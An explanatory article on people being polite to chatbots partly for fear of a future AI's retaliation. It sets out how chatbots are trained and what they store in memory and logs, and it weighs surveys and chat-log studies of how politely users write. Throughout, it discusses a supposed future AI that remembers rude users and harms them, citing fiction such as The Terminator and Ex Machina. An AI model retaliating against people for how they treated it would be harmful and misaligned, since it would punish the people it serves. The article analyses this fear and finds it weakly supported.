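# Being polite to chatbots for fear of future AI retaliation

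## What precautionary politeness is and how a chatbot is made

Many people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some people do so partly in case a future AI takes power and remembers who was rude. Precautionary politeness is being polite to an AI system in order to protect oneself from harm by a future AI.

The idea drew wide attention in April 2025. On 15 April a user of the social network X wondered how much money OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had lost in electricity costs from people saying "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day in a post reproduced by the Latin Times: "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know".

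Altman's figure was probably a quip. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran 10,000 conversations ending in a "thank you" through a small, freely available model and measured the electricity used for each reply. The average was 0.245 watt-hours, enough to run a 5-watt bulb for nearly three minutes. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, ten million dollars would pay for some 400 billion such replies. This does not refute Altman, since OpenAI's models are presumably larger and electricity is not the only cost, but he gave no basis for his figure.

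He also did not say what it is that one never knows. In *Should You Thank Your AI?*, the philosopher Evan Arnet (2025) considers two worries that the phrase might hint at. One is that the system may actually be conscious. The other is that AI overlords are on their way and it is in our own interest to be nice. Only politeness motivated by the second worry is precautionary politeness.

Most reasons for being polite to a chatbot don't involve fear. According to Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, Nathan Bos, who studies relations between people and AI at Johns Hopkins University, attributes his habit of saying "thank you" to a well-mannered Michigan upbringing. He says "please" because it marks what follows as a request, which he thinks makes it easier for the model to respond well. The psychologist Sherry Turkle told the magazine that she regards politeness to AI as a form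 of self-respect. She worries that people who get used to barking orders at a machine will start doing it to each other.

Concern for the AI's own welfare is the motive most easily confused with precaution, since both treat the system as something a person could wrong. Arnet discusses it under the heading of "moral patients", beings such as newborns and animals, to which people owe consideration without expecting ethical conduct in return. He thinks current chatbots are poor candidates for this status. Concern for welfare aims to protect the AI, whereas precaution aims to protect the user, perhaps from a system that feels nothing. As a rough test, a person's "please" is precautionary if they would stop saying it given proof that no future AI could ever learn of the conversation. One person may have several of these motives at once.

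TechRadar's *Who has time to be polite to ChatGPT?* describes a fairly pure case, an acquaintance of the writer who is polite because they believe AI will one day be in charge and "will somehow remember them". The writer is unpersuaded, and jokes about killer robots sparing Kevin because he always said thank you. TRT World's *Saying ‘Thank you’ to ChatGPT burns through millions* cites a survey in which 18 percent of polite American users gave protection in an AI uprising as their reason.

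### The three links

The word "somehow" hides most of the difficulty. For the acquaintance to be right, three things must be true together:

- Record: the system keeps a record of how the person treated it.
- Attitude: the record changes the system's attitude to that person.
- Inheritance: a later, more powerful system inherits the attitude and acts on it.

If any one of the three links fails, the fear has no basis. A log that stays on a company's server and never alters any model's behaviour is a record, but it gives no model an attitude towards the user. A chatbot that turns curt after an insult but behaves as usual in the next conversation has shown something like an attitude, but no later system inherits it. A later system might instead go through the old logs itself and become hostile only then, but the logs would still have to survive, reach that system and turn it against the people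 in them.

Because all the links must hold, their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives the record an even chance, the attitude an even chance if there is a record, and the inheritance an even chance if there are both should put the chance of all three at one in eight. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how three steps that are each plausible can be fairly unlikely together.

The polite person fears retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because of how that person treated an AI system. This is narrower than the general worry that a powerful AI might be dangerous. An AI that harmed everybody, or people who happened to be in its way, would not be retaliating, and having said "please" to chatbots would not protect anyone from it. This fear is also narrower than Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people for not having helped to build it.

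### How a chatbot is made

Whether the links can hold depends on how the software works. Suppose Tom pastes a sentence from his job application into a chatbot and types, "Fix this sentence, you useless machine." The chatbot returns a corrected sentence, and Tom then types, "Shorter."

The software first splits Tom's message, including the insult, into tokens, the units of text that a model works on. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

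The model itself consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, together with code that uses them. The code combines Tom's tokens with the weights and calculates, for every token in the model's vocabulary, how probable it is as the next one. The software picks a token with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In symbols, each step computes

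P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ; W)

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens so far and W stands for the weights. As the answer grows, the list of tokens gets longer. W stays the same throughout.

The values in W come from training, which has two main stages. They start out arbitrary, so the model's predictions are close to random. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a text, such as OpenAI's example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. According to OpenAI (2023), pretraining a large model involves trillions of words and takes months on a supercomputer.

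The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer it. When someone asks the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write a story about a princess, it usually just extends the request, for instance with "about a princess who loves horses". It might have continued Tom's message with a second insult, since one insult often follows another in human writing.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and rate the model's own answers, and further training on these samples and ratings shifts the weights towards the kind of answer people preferred. Because of this training, Tom gets a corrected sentence rather than a quarrel. OpenAI describes the datasets for this stage as relatively small and carefully engineered.

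It is also why the answers seem to come from somebody. The character that a model presents in its answers is its persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people and fictional characters from the training text, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper offers this as a useful way to think about AI assistants, but it is not established fact. If it is roughly right, Tom insulted something like a character in a story, and whether "it" took offence depends on what sort of character training has produced. That matters for the attitude link, because the training text contains many stories about wronged machines.

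Tom's second message, "Shorter.", makes sense to the model only because the software sends the whole conversation again, including the original sentence, the insult and the corrected version, with the new word at the end. Delavande and colleagues did the same in their experiment, sending the model each "thank you" with the entire conversation before it. The energy the model used on this text, before the reply got going, rose linearly with the text's length. A model's context window is the text it can read at one time, including the current conversation. The insult remains in the window as long as Tom stays in this chat, and it can affect the third answer as easily as the first. If he opens a new chat, the window starts without it.

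None of this changes the weights. OpenAI describes training, which adjusts the weights, and answering, which uses them, as separate operations. Many other people are using the same weights while Tom types, and his insult doesn't affect the answers they get. This doesn't match the idea of a single mind that meets every user in turn and becomes a little fonder or more bitter each time.

According to the formula, the model's output depends only on the tokens, W and the random pick. An old conversation can therefore affect later behaviour in only two ways, both of which happen in practice. Its text can return among the tokens, as when a product's saved memory places notes or past chats in the context window. It can also be used in later training, which changes W. OpenAI names its users as one source of training information and lets them opt out. Fixed weights therefore do not rule out the record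 link, but they do mean that any record must be either stored text or a trace left in the weights by later training, and that the model is not processing Tom's remark while he is away.

### Why people treat machines socially

People reacted to computers as if they were people long before today's chatbots existed. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. It had a limited stock of responses, but Delavande and colleagues recount that many early users became convinced it understood their feelings.

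The best-known experiments on the subject took place at Stanford University in the 1990s, and researchers call their central finding "computers are social actors". In one experiment, a desktop computer presented students with twenty facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave them a test of twelve questions and praised its own performance as a tutor. Afterwards, some students rated the computer on the machine they had just used, and others did so on an identical machine in another room. The designers had removed nearly everything that might suggest a person, so the computer had no face or voice and never referred to itself as "I". Even so, students who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on an index out of ten, while those who switched machines gave it 4.5.

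In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) compare this to an author phoning to ask how you liked his book. You would answer him more kindly than you would a stranger. By then they had counted thirty-five studies in which people applied social or natural responses to media. They offer an evolutionary explanation. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain reacts first and makes corrections later, if at all. On this account, people can be polite to a machine without fearing it or holding any belief about it.

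The politeness result, which rested on ten students in each group, has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found no difference, with scores of 5.7 on both the same machine and the other. Heyselaar interprets this to mean that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. She also mentions an explanation she did not test. People now tend to assume that all computers are connected, so her participants may have been polite on both machines because they expected the first to find out what they told the second. That would be a small version of the assumption behind precautionary politeness. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a later paper, takes the failed replication into account and still expects, but does not show, that the effect will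 hold for chatbots, which are newer and give off much richer social signals than a desktop computer.

A reflex of this sort could explain the "thank you", but it does not explain the thought of revenge, which people get from films. Scientific American describes a running joke, as old as ChatGPT, that the rude will be toast when the AI uprising comes, and cites a December 2022 post saying that anyone who leaves out the "please" has clearly never seen a sci-fi movie. But the films offer less support for being polite than the joke assumes. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network sets out to exterminate all humans, polite or not. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot kills the inventor who kept her locked up, which looks like retaliation, but she also leaves a young man trapped in the building even though he was kind to her and helped her escape.

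Reeves and Nass found that their participants were not aware of treating computers like people, and concluded that asking them would not settle whether they did. Any attempt to count the people who are polite out of fear has the same problem. Someone who thanks a chatbot by reflex and is later asked why in a survey has to come up with a reason, and may choose the robot uprising because it is familiar and amusing.

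## Surveys and chat logs on who is polite and why

The 18 percent that TRT World cited matches a result from a December 2024 survey by Future, TechRadar's publisher. Journalists still quote the figure as evidence that people fear revenge from AI. It represents about sixty people who picked the same answer from a list.

### The Future survey

TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. About half of them used AI, which seems to have included smart speakers as well as chatbots. Two-thirds of the American users said they were polite to it. Of those polite users, 18 percent said they did it in case of an AI uprising, and the rest said they did it because it is nice to say "please" and "thank you". In the table below, each percentage is a share of the row above it.

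| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 510 people | 518 people |
| Use AI | 51%, about 260 | 45%, about 233 |
| Are polite to it | 67%, about 174 | 71%, about 165 |
| Give an uprising as the reason | 18%, about 31 | 17%, about 28 |

Therefore, 12 percent of Americans who use AI (0.67 × 0.18) are polite to it for fear of retaliation, and the British share is the same. TechRadar describes this as 12 percent of respondents, but it is nearer 6 percent of everyone who took part.

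If the 260 people were a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error on the 12 percent figure would be about four percentage points, so the true share among American AI users could plausibly be 8 or 16 percent. TechRadar does not describe how Future found its participants, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The form of the question matters too. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* reports that 55 percent of American users are consistently polite, 12 percent are polite because they fear a robot uprising, 20 percent skip the courtesies for efficiency, and 13 percent don't think AI is worthy of them. The four figures add up to 100 percent, and the first two add up to the 67 percent who are polite, so participants apparently had to choose one of four answers, each combining a habit with a reason.

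A question like this could undercount or overcount fear. Someone who says "please" mainly because of their upbringing, and a little out of fear of robots, would have chosen the first answer, so the results would not show their fear. But the question also listed the uprising alongside three duller answers, so people who would not have thought of it themselves could choose it as a joke. Tom's Guide calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek".

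Tom's Guide also reports that the fear answer fell from 18 percent in the previous poll, while plain politeness rose from 49 to 55 percent. Those figures would put the polite total at 67 percent in both polls, but TechRadar reports a rise of three points among Americans over three months. The two accounts would agree if the earlier fear figure was 15 percent and Tom's Guide swapped it with the earlier figure for efficiency. Fear would then have dropped by three points, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

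Other outlets misreported the result. GovTech's *How many people are polite to AI* states that 82 percent of polite American users were being nice and 12 percent feared an uprising, but the 12 percent is a share of all users. Infobae's *Miedo a las máquinas o simple educación* (2026) reports that two in ten people are polite out of fear, a figure it takes from the website JeuxVideo. This seems to be the 18 percent figure for polite Americans, rounded up and applied to people in general.

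TechRadar's *I stopped saying thanks to ChatGPT* changes the meaning of the survey answer by saying that the 12 percent are polite because they believe AI will "remember" them if it ever becomes like Skynet, the computer network in *The Terminator*. The answers published by Future's own titles mention an uprising but not memory. TechRadar's first article comes close when it describes these people as "banking on their previous politeness as a means of survival", but this reads like the writer's interpretation. A person can tick "in case of an uprising" without any definite idea of how the machines would know who had been polite. Using the word "remember" attributes to sixty people a belief that AI would keep a record of their politeness, which Future apparently never asked them about.

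TechRadar's *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* attributes the same figures, 70 percent polite and 12 percent fearful, to a Future survey of February 2026. This is probably the old survey with a new date, since the numbers and the description are identical. Future still polls people about AI, as TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* shows, so it may have repeated the question and got the same result, but there is no good reason to count the 2026 figures as a second piece of evidence.

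### The belief that behaviour will count

The American polling company Talker Research found a much larger number in an online survey of 2,000 people between 21 and 24 June 2024. In that survey, 39 percent thought our past behaviour towards AI, Alexa, Siri "and all things robot" would one day be taken into account somehow.

People can hold this belief about the future without acting on it. It is also so vague that someone who expects a phone to adapt to its owner's tone could agree with it, and so could someone who expects an employer to read old chats. The wording suggests a record and a consequence but doesn't specify who would judge or whether the consequence would be harmful, so a person could agree while expecting only a reward for good manners.

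Talker also asked the polite respondents for their reasons. Of these, 68 percent chose "It's just my way," and 29 percent felt that everyone deserves manners, whether human or not. Talker does not specify whether people could choose more than one reason. If they could choose only one, at most 3 percent of the polite group, or about 26 of 880 people, gave fear as their reason. If they could choose several, the share who chose fear is unknown.

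If precaution makes much difference to politeness, the 39 percent who expect their behaviour to count should say "please" more often than the rest. Talker could have checked this because it asked the same people both questions, but it did not publish the comparison.

The results Talker published show a large difference by age, with 56 percent of Generation Z calling themselves polite to AI, compared with 39 percent of baby boomers. Men and women are about equally likely to think that AI deserves manners, but 34 percent of men and 20 percent of women agree that it is fine to be rude to or shout at a machine with no feelings. Talker recruited respondents from panels that people join for small rewards. It set quotas to get a suitable mix but did not weight the answers, so the figures may not hold for Americans in general, and they leave out people who are not online.

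The press has distorted Talker's 39 percent figure much as it did Future's 12 percent. Los Andes' *Una investigación afirma que el 39% piensa que algún día ChatGPT podría* turns it into a belief that systems such as ChatGPT could "remember" how we treat them. Movieguide's *Should We Be Polite to AI?* goes further and says 39 percent of Americans are careful with their words because of what they believe, which turns a belief into a motive. That claim is also hard to reconcile with Talker's own results, in which only 44 percent were polite at all and more than two-thirds of those attributed it to habit.

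### How often people say "please"

The number of people who count as polite depends heavily on the question. On 30 April 2025, two weeks after Altman's post, the polling company YouGov asked 3,516 American adults whether people should be polite to chatbots. The most popular answer got 46 percent (YouGov, *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots*, 2025). People can approve of good manners without practising them, so this result doesn't show how many are polite to chatbots.

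That summer YouGov asked more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries about their own habits. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, an article YouGov itself produced, reports that 43 percent regularly say "please" or "thank you", while 18 percent always do and 17 percent never do. Women were slightly more likely than men to answer "always". The gap was widest in the United States, where women were 14 points more likely than men to use polite language. Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) gives the results by country. The share who always or often use these words ranges from 55.5 percent in the United Arab Emirates to 31.1 percent in Denmark. It is 45.4 percent in the United Kingdom and 32.3 percent in the United States.

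Future's survey had put the American figure at 67 percent half a year earlier. The difference is probably because Future offered four answers, none of which fit people who are polite now and then, and many of them chose one that counted as polite. It is unlikely that half of all polite Americans stopped being polite in six months.

The British results fit this explanation. In July 2025 the pollster Ipsos asked adults aged 16 to 75 how often they use polite language with chatbots and other AI tools. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) shows that 67 percent of the 1,807 people to whom the question applied answered "always" or "sometimes", 10 percent "hardly ever" and 14 percent "never". So about two-thirds of British users are polite at least sometimes, but fewer than half are polite often, and perhaps a fifth are polite only occasionally. The Ipsos press release, *Nearly one in five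 give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, describes the 67 percent as "three in four", which is roughly right only if one leaves out the people who didn't know.

Ipsos asked people what they thought politeness achieves, though not why they were polite. Thirty-six percent thought it makes a helpful answer more likely, 32 percent that it makes the answer more detailed, and 30 percent that it makes it more accurate. About half thought it makes no difference to any of these. Experiments would have to settle whether politeness helps, but people who believe it does have a selfish reason to say "please" that doesn't depend on fear of retaliation, because they expect the benefit in the next reply.

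In the same poll, 56 percent agreed that the advance of AI threatens the current structure of society, which is a different concern from fear of retaliation by AI.

Surveys from 2026 add little quantitative evidence. Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* quotes some office workers' reasons for being courteous, taken from a survey that Talker Research ran for TripleTen, an online technology school. One thought the word "please" gets a better response even when the request is badly worded. Another didn't want to get into the habit of being rude, even to a robot. A third wanted to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over". This last answer contains all three links and is the most complete statement of precautionary politeness in these surveys. The article presents it as "survival humor" and gives no count of similar answers.

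Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 29 percent of American adults named chatbots as the first technology that comes to mind when they think about AI. Only 8 percent named robots and science fiction, though these ideas can still influence people who don't think of them first.

### The debate on Zhihu

A survey that offers the uprising as an answer cannot show how many people would have thought of it unprompted. For that, it helps to look at what people write without a list of options. Early in the rise of generative AI, someone on Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, asked whether we should say "thank you" to AI. The question attracted millions of views and 361 answers. *To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question*, by Zhu and Chu, classifies the 287 relevant answers by attitude and reason.

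Of these, 64 percent were in favour of thanking AI, 21 percent were against, and 15 percent were ambiguous or attached conditions. The most common reason among supporters was to get "better results, model, or human future", which covers the hope that politeness will produce more useful replies and that polite users will help to align AI with human values. A close second was what Zhu and Chu call "just-in-case thinking", thanking AI as a precaution in case it becomes sentient.

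People in this debate often came up with the precautionary reason on their own. It may also be part of the most common reason, since people who thank a chatbot for the sake of humanity's future presumably have some idea of what could go wrong. But they hope to make AI kinder to everyone, while people who are polite as a precaution hope to be treated better than those who are rude.

Zhu and Chu add, however, that the just-in-case answers were "almost a satirical take". They also counted written answers, and the people who write them are not typical users. Someone with a good joke about robot overlords has a reason to share it with an audience of millions, while someone who thanks a chatbot out of habit has little to say about it and may never post. The debate therefore shows that the idea is familiar in China as well as in English-speaking countries, but it is weaker evidence of how many people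 act on it.

A few people answering on Zhihu thought that showing gratitude to AI was too nice, since AI might bring dangers such as job losses. They shared the unease of the just-in-case group but concluded that people should be less friendly to machines.

### What users think a chatbot remembers and feels

Someone who sincerely fears retaliation must believe that an AI can remember them and hold a grudge. Researchers have studied related beliefs, and most people who hold them don't seem afraid.

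In the Ipsos poll of the British public, 13 percent agreed that AI is capable of feeling emotion and 64 percent disagreed, so few people think the chatbot they are using now can be hurt. Those who disagreed could still be polite as a precaution, because a machine could punish people without feeling anything, and because the poll was about AI as it is today.

*Digital Companionship* (2025) compares ChatGPT users with users of Replika, a chatbot designed as a companion. Replika users rated their chatbot much higher for sentience, with an average of 5.43 against 2.14, a large gap of 1.09 standard deviations. But their average rating for fear was lower, at 1.02 against 1.90 for ChatGPT users. It should have been higher if belief in a chatbot's mind led people to fear it.

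The comparison between Replika and ChatGPT users fits poorly with the idea that people imagine a chatbot has a mind and then start to worry that it holds grudges. But it doesn't show that believing in a chatbot's mind makes people less afraid. People who found Replika frightening probably wouldn't have kept it as a companion, so the comparison leaves out many of those who might both believe in a chatbot's mind and fear it. The question was also about fear in general, and ChatGPT users may be afraid of wrong answers or unemployment.

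Memory can have a similar effect. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews with people who talk to chatbots about personal matters. One participant who had lost their father often discussed their grief with a chatbot, which would bring up earlier conversations and tell them that their feelings made sense given what they had said. The participant took this memory as a form of understanding. Almost all the participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most said they did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations.

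These people believe in a version of the record link, and some products do store past chats. Yet they respond by confiding in the system. Those who had doubts worried about what might happen to information they gave away, such as their medical history. That worry would be just as reasonable for someone who had never been rude to a chatbot.

People can also be kind to a chatbot because it seems sad. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could help or comfort a chatbot that had made mistakes and had no power over anyone. Of those who explained why they had helped, 28 mentioned empathy. Another 21, all of whom had used a chatbot that expressed emotion, said they were willing to help because it felt sad. Participants who declined to comfort the chatbot mainly said that it was only a program and had no real emotions.

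### Politeness in the chat logs

All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may remember being more polite than they were. The best evidence on what they actually type comes from *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Anthropic used Clio, a tool that labels each conversation with a language model, and gave the researchers only the totals for groups of conversations.

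One of the labels described how the user addressed the chatbot.

| Label | What it covers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Hostile, condescending or demeaning language | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | A matter-of-fact tone without the usual polite words | 11.6% |
| Polite | Words such as "please" and "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
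| Deferential | Excessive politeness or apology, as in "I'm sorry to ask" | 0.4% |

Only 6 percent of the conversations, about 15,000, were polite or deferential, whereas two-thirds of people in the surveys by Future and Ipsos call themselves polite.

Much of the gap may come from the fact that surveys count people, while Shao and colleagues counted conversations. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the 67 percent of people who said in the Ipsos poll that they are sometimes polite would need to be polite in only about 9 percent of their conversations, or one in eleven, to produce the 6 percent in the logs.

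In YouGov's survey of 17 countries, 18 percent of AI users said they are always polite to chatbots. If they were right about themselves and chatted about as much as other people, they alone would make at least 18 percent of conversations polite, but the share in the chat logs is a third of that.

In Future's survey, 12 percent of AI users gave an uprising as their reason for being polite, and TechRadar describes the survey's polite respondents as "always polite". If fear made that 12 percent polite every time, they would produce twice as many polite conversations as the logs contain for all motives. Either these people are much less consistent than they claim, or the survey and the logs are not comparable.

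The survey and chat-log results might differ for several reasons. The logs come from one product, Claude.ai, whose users may be brisker than the public. Many use it for work, such as software problems and legal documents, and people pasting in an error message don't usually say "please". The study left out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks, so the logs don't cover every way people use Claude. Anthropic had also removed the conversations that broke its usage rules, fewer than 5 percent of the total, and these may have been abusive more often than the rest.

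Each conversation also got a single label for its overall tone. Conversations averaged from 6.5 turns for trivial tasks to 12.4 for the most serious ones. A user who says "please" in the first message and then gives ten bare commands would say they were polite, but a model judging the whole conversation might well label it blunt.

It is hard to know how often this happened, because Shao and colleagues checked the labels on only a few conversations. For each type of label, they hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. At first the model agreed with them 56 percent of the time across all types of label, so they rewrote its instructions until it agreed on every example. But if only one conversation in seventeen is polite, a set of ten may easily contain no polite ones. The researchers could not check the labels against the Claude.ai conversations, and they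 expect a small number of labels to be wrong.

The distribution itself gives some cause for caution. In a pilot, Shao and colleagues measured how evenly each type of label was spread over its categories, using the formula

H_norm = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of conversations in category i and K is the number of categories. The result is 1 if all the categories are equally common and 0 if every conversation gets the same label. The best-spread labels in the pilot scored between 0.75 and 0.80. The final politeness figures work out at about 0.40, because so many conversations are blunt. That may simply be how people write to Claude. It may also mean that the model chose "blunt" whenever it was unsure. On some of the numerical scales in the study, the researchers had to add a sixth point to discourage the model from settling on the middle.

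Counts of how often people are polite to AI range from 6 to 70 percent, depending on the setting and the rule for counting, so no single number is a good measure. The 70 percent figure comes from fonio.ai, a company with an interest in the subject. According to the TechRadar article that misdated the Future survey, the company found that 7 in 10 British calls to AI assistants included a "please" or a "thank you", and that 12 percent of callers apologised. A single word was enough for a call to qualify, and people tend to end phone calls with thanks, whoever is at the other end. The fonio.ai calls were spoken and the Claude.ai chats were typed, so neither set of figures is representative of the other setting.

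Counts of rudeness vary in the same way. Only 0.9 percent of the Claude.ai conversations were rude. In Talker's 2024 survey, 7 percent of people said they were sometimes impolite to AI. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once. All three can be true, because someone who has sworn at a chatbot once in two hundred conversations counts toward Tidio's majority but hardly shows up in the logs. Tidio also found that people who swear at chatbots still thank them, often in the same conversation, so their thanks would not leave a clean record for a future AI.

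### Jokes and motives

Three accounts describe the precautionary answer as a joke or something close to one. Tom's Guide described the fear as tongue-in-cheek, Zhu and Chu as almost satire, and the report on the office workers as survival humour. They may all be right, but none of them asked the people concerned whether they were joking. People joke about things that worry them slightly, and someone can laugh at the idea of robot overlords, give it a one-in-a-thousand chance and still say "please" because it takes little effort. A ticked survey box doesn't show whether the person was joking, half joking or frightened.

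Pollsters could easily improve their surveys by asking people how likely they think it is that a future AI will harm those who were rude, and whether they would still say "please" if it could never find out. Someone who gives a probability near zero, or who would still say it, was probably joking or has a more important reason for being polite.

Even a sincere fear of retaliation might not change how people behave. Chat logs can't show whether it does, because people type the same "thank you" out of fear as out of habit. To find out, researchers would have to change only the fear. They could, for example, assure half of a group of users that their chats will be deleted after the session and never used to train a model, then compare how often each half says "please". If fear of being remembered makes people more polite, the half given the assurance should say it less often. None of the researchers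 and pollsters described here ran such a test.

Future's figure of 12 percent of AI users probably overstates how many are polite mainly out of fear, because it includes people who were joking. The number who are slightly worried but would be polite anyway could be a good deal larger, and nobody has measured it.

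## What a chatbot system keeps of a conversation

A future AI can hold Tom's rudeness against him only if some trace of it survives. The record link is the easiest of the three to check, because companies publish rules on what they store and researchers have measured how much of their training text models retain. Tom's message, "Fix this sentence, you useless machine", starts in the context window of a single chat. It may then reach the product's saved memory, the company's logs, a training set and, through training, the model's weights. It can last for years in some of these places but leaves almost no trace in others.

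The insult stays in the context window while Tom continues the chat. The product also saves the chat in his history, so the insult remains after he closes the browser. If he reopens the chat six months later and types "Now make it more formal", the software sends the old text again, including the insult. By then the product may run a newer model, which would receive an insult Tom wrote to the older one. This is the simplest way for a later system to receive an old insult, but it only happens if Tom goes back to the chat himself.

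### Saved memory

Saved memory carries information between chats without Tom reopening anything. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American developers as of May 2025. Four of the developers (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) offered chatbots that personalized their answers across sessions, while Anthropic's policies did not specify such a feature. By late 2026 Claude also had one, on by default for personal accounts.

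ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Saved memories are notes that the user asks for or that ChatGPT writes down as useful context, and ChatGPT stores them separately from the chats. ChatGPT can also draw on the chat history itself, which since April 2025 has meant all of a user's past conversations, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum. The newest version also maintains and updates a broad summary.

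If Tom opens a new chat and asks for help preparing for an interview, the software looks for stored information likely to improve the answer and adds it to the context window along with his question. The model receives both as text. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't search chat history for every response or retain every detail.

Claude saves individual topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can start with the new date. An older version of the feature, which a few organizations still use, writes a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats when the user asks about them. This is a form of retrieval, in which software fetches old text and puts it into the context window.

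Gemini's Memory feature refers to the user's saved chats and generates "personalized insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The setting is on by default, at least in the version that Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced. Users can also give Gemini information about themselves to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car".

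None of the three companies says whether its memory feature records how polite a user is. Anthropic comes closest, listing "communication preferences and working style" among the things its feature remembers. A useful note from Tom's chat would record that he is applying for jobs and prefers short answers. A note that he was rude would do little to improve his next cover letter, so software that selects for usefulness will probably leave it out. But a note that long answers irritate him could be useful, and it would describe his temper as well as his preferences. Someone who swears in every chat is more likely to get such a note than someone who swore once.

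According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory also leaves out anything that violates the company's usage policy. If some abuse of a chatbot breaks that policy, it may be less likely to be saved than an ordinary insult.

A search of past chats, by contrast, can bring back the original words. If Tom asks Claude to find the sentence they worked on in March, the retrieved passage may well include "you useless machine". The model would then see the insult word for word, but only because Tom had asked for the search.

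Users can inspect and delete what these products remember, but deleting a chat does not have the same effect in all three.

| | Where to see it | How to remove it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory settings, or by asking ChatGPT | Delete the saved memory and the chat it came from | Logs of deleted saved memories, for up to 30 days |
| Claude | Memory settings, listed by topic | Delete the topic, or reset the whole memory | The original chat, until the user deletes it too |
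| Gemini | Saved information in the settings, past chats in Gemini Apps Activity | Delete every chat that contains the information | Copies that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete the notes saved from it. Tom could delete the chat with the insult, and the system could still have a note about his temper. ChatGPT also has a button labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes it refer to a piece of information less often but doesn't delete the source. If Tom turns memory off altogether, his old chats stay in the history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if he turns memory back on. All three products offer a temporary or incognito mode that keeps a chat out of memory.

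With saved memory, a chatbot system does keep a record of a conversation, in a limited sense. The notes belong to Tom's account, so they can affect his next conversation but not the answers other people get. Because the notes are text, a later model can still use them after it replaces the one that wrote them.

Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory to other AI services, and Google lets them import memories and chats into Gemini. Google treats imported chats like any others, including by using them to train its models. An insult that Tom typed to one chatbot could therefore reach the maker of another, but only if he imported the chat himself.

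### Logs and training sets

Saved memory is the part of the record that Tom can easily see. The company also stores his conversations, sometimes in copies he can't access, and may train later models on them.

King and colleagues read 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked sub-policies and help pages. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on their users' chats by default. For Amazon, they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface because the written policies didn't cover this. Every developer also appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, even where ordinary chats had a time limit. The documents use the word "may" so often that Tom can learn from them what a company allows itself to do with chats in general, but not what happened to his.

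Anthropic made the biggest change in the period. Until September 2025 it trained on chats only if the user had agreed, and since then it has trained on them unless the user opts out. The table below uses the companies' own pages from 2026 where these give a rule. Entries marked 2025 come from King and colleagues, and the rules they describe may have changed since.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
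|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on personal chats by default | Yes | Yes (2025) | Yes, for adults |
| How to stop it | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Opt out (2025) | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| How long ordinary chats last | No fixed limit (2025) | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training (2025) | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | 30 days (2025) | No figure for personal accounts | 72 hours |

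Paying organizations usually get better terms than individuals. OpenAI, for example, does not train on chats from its business and education plans by default.

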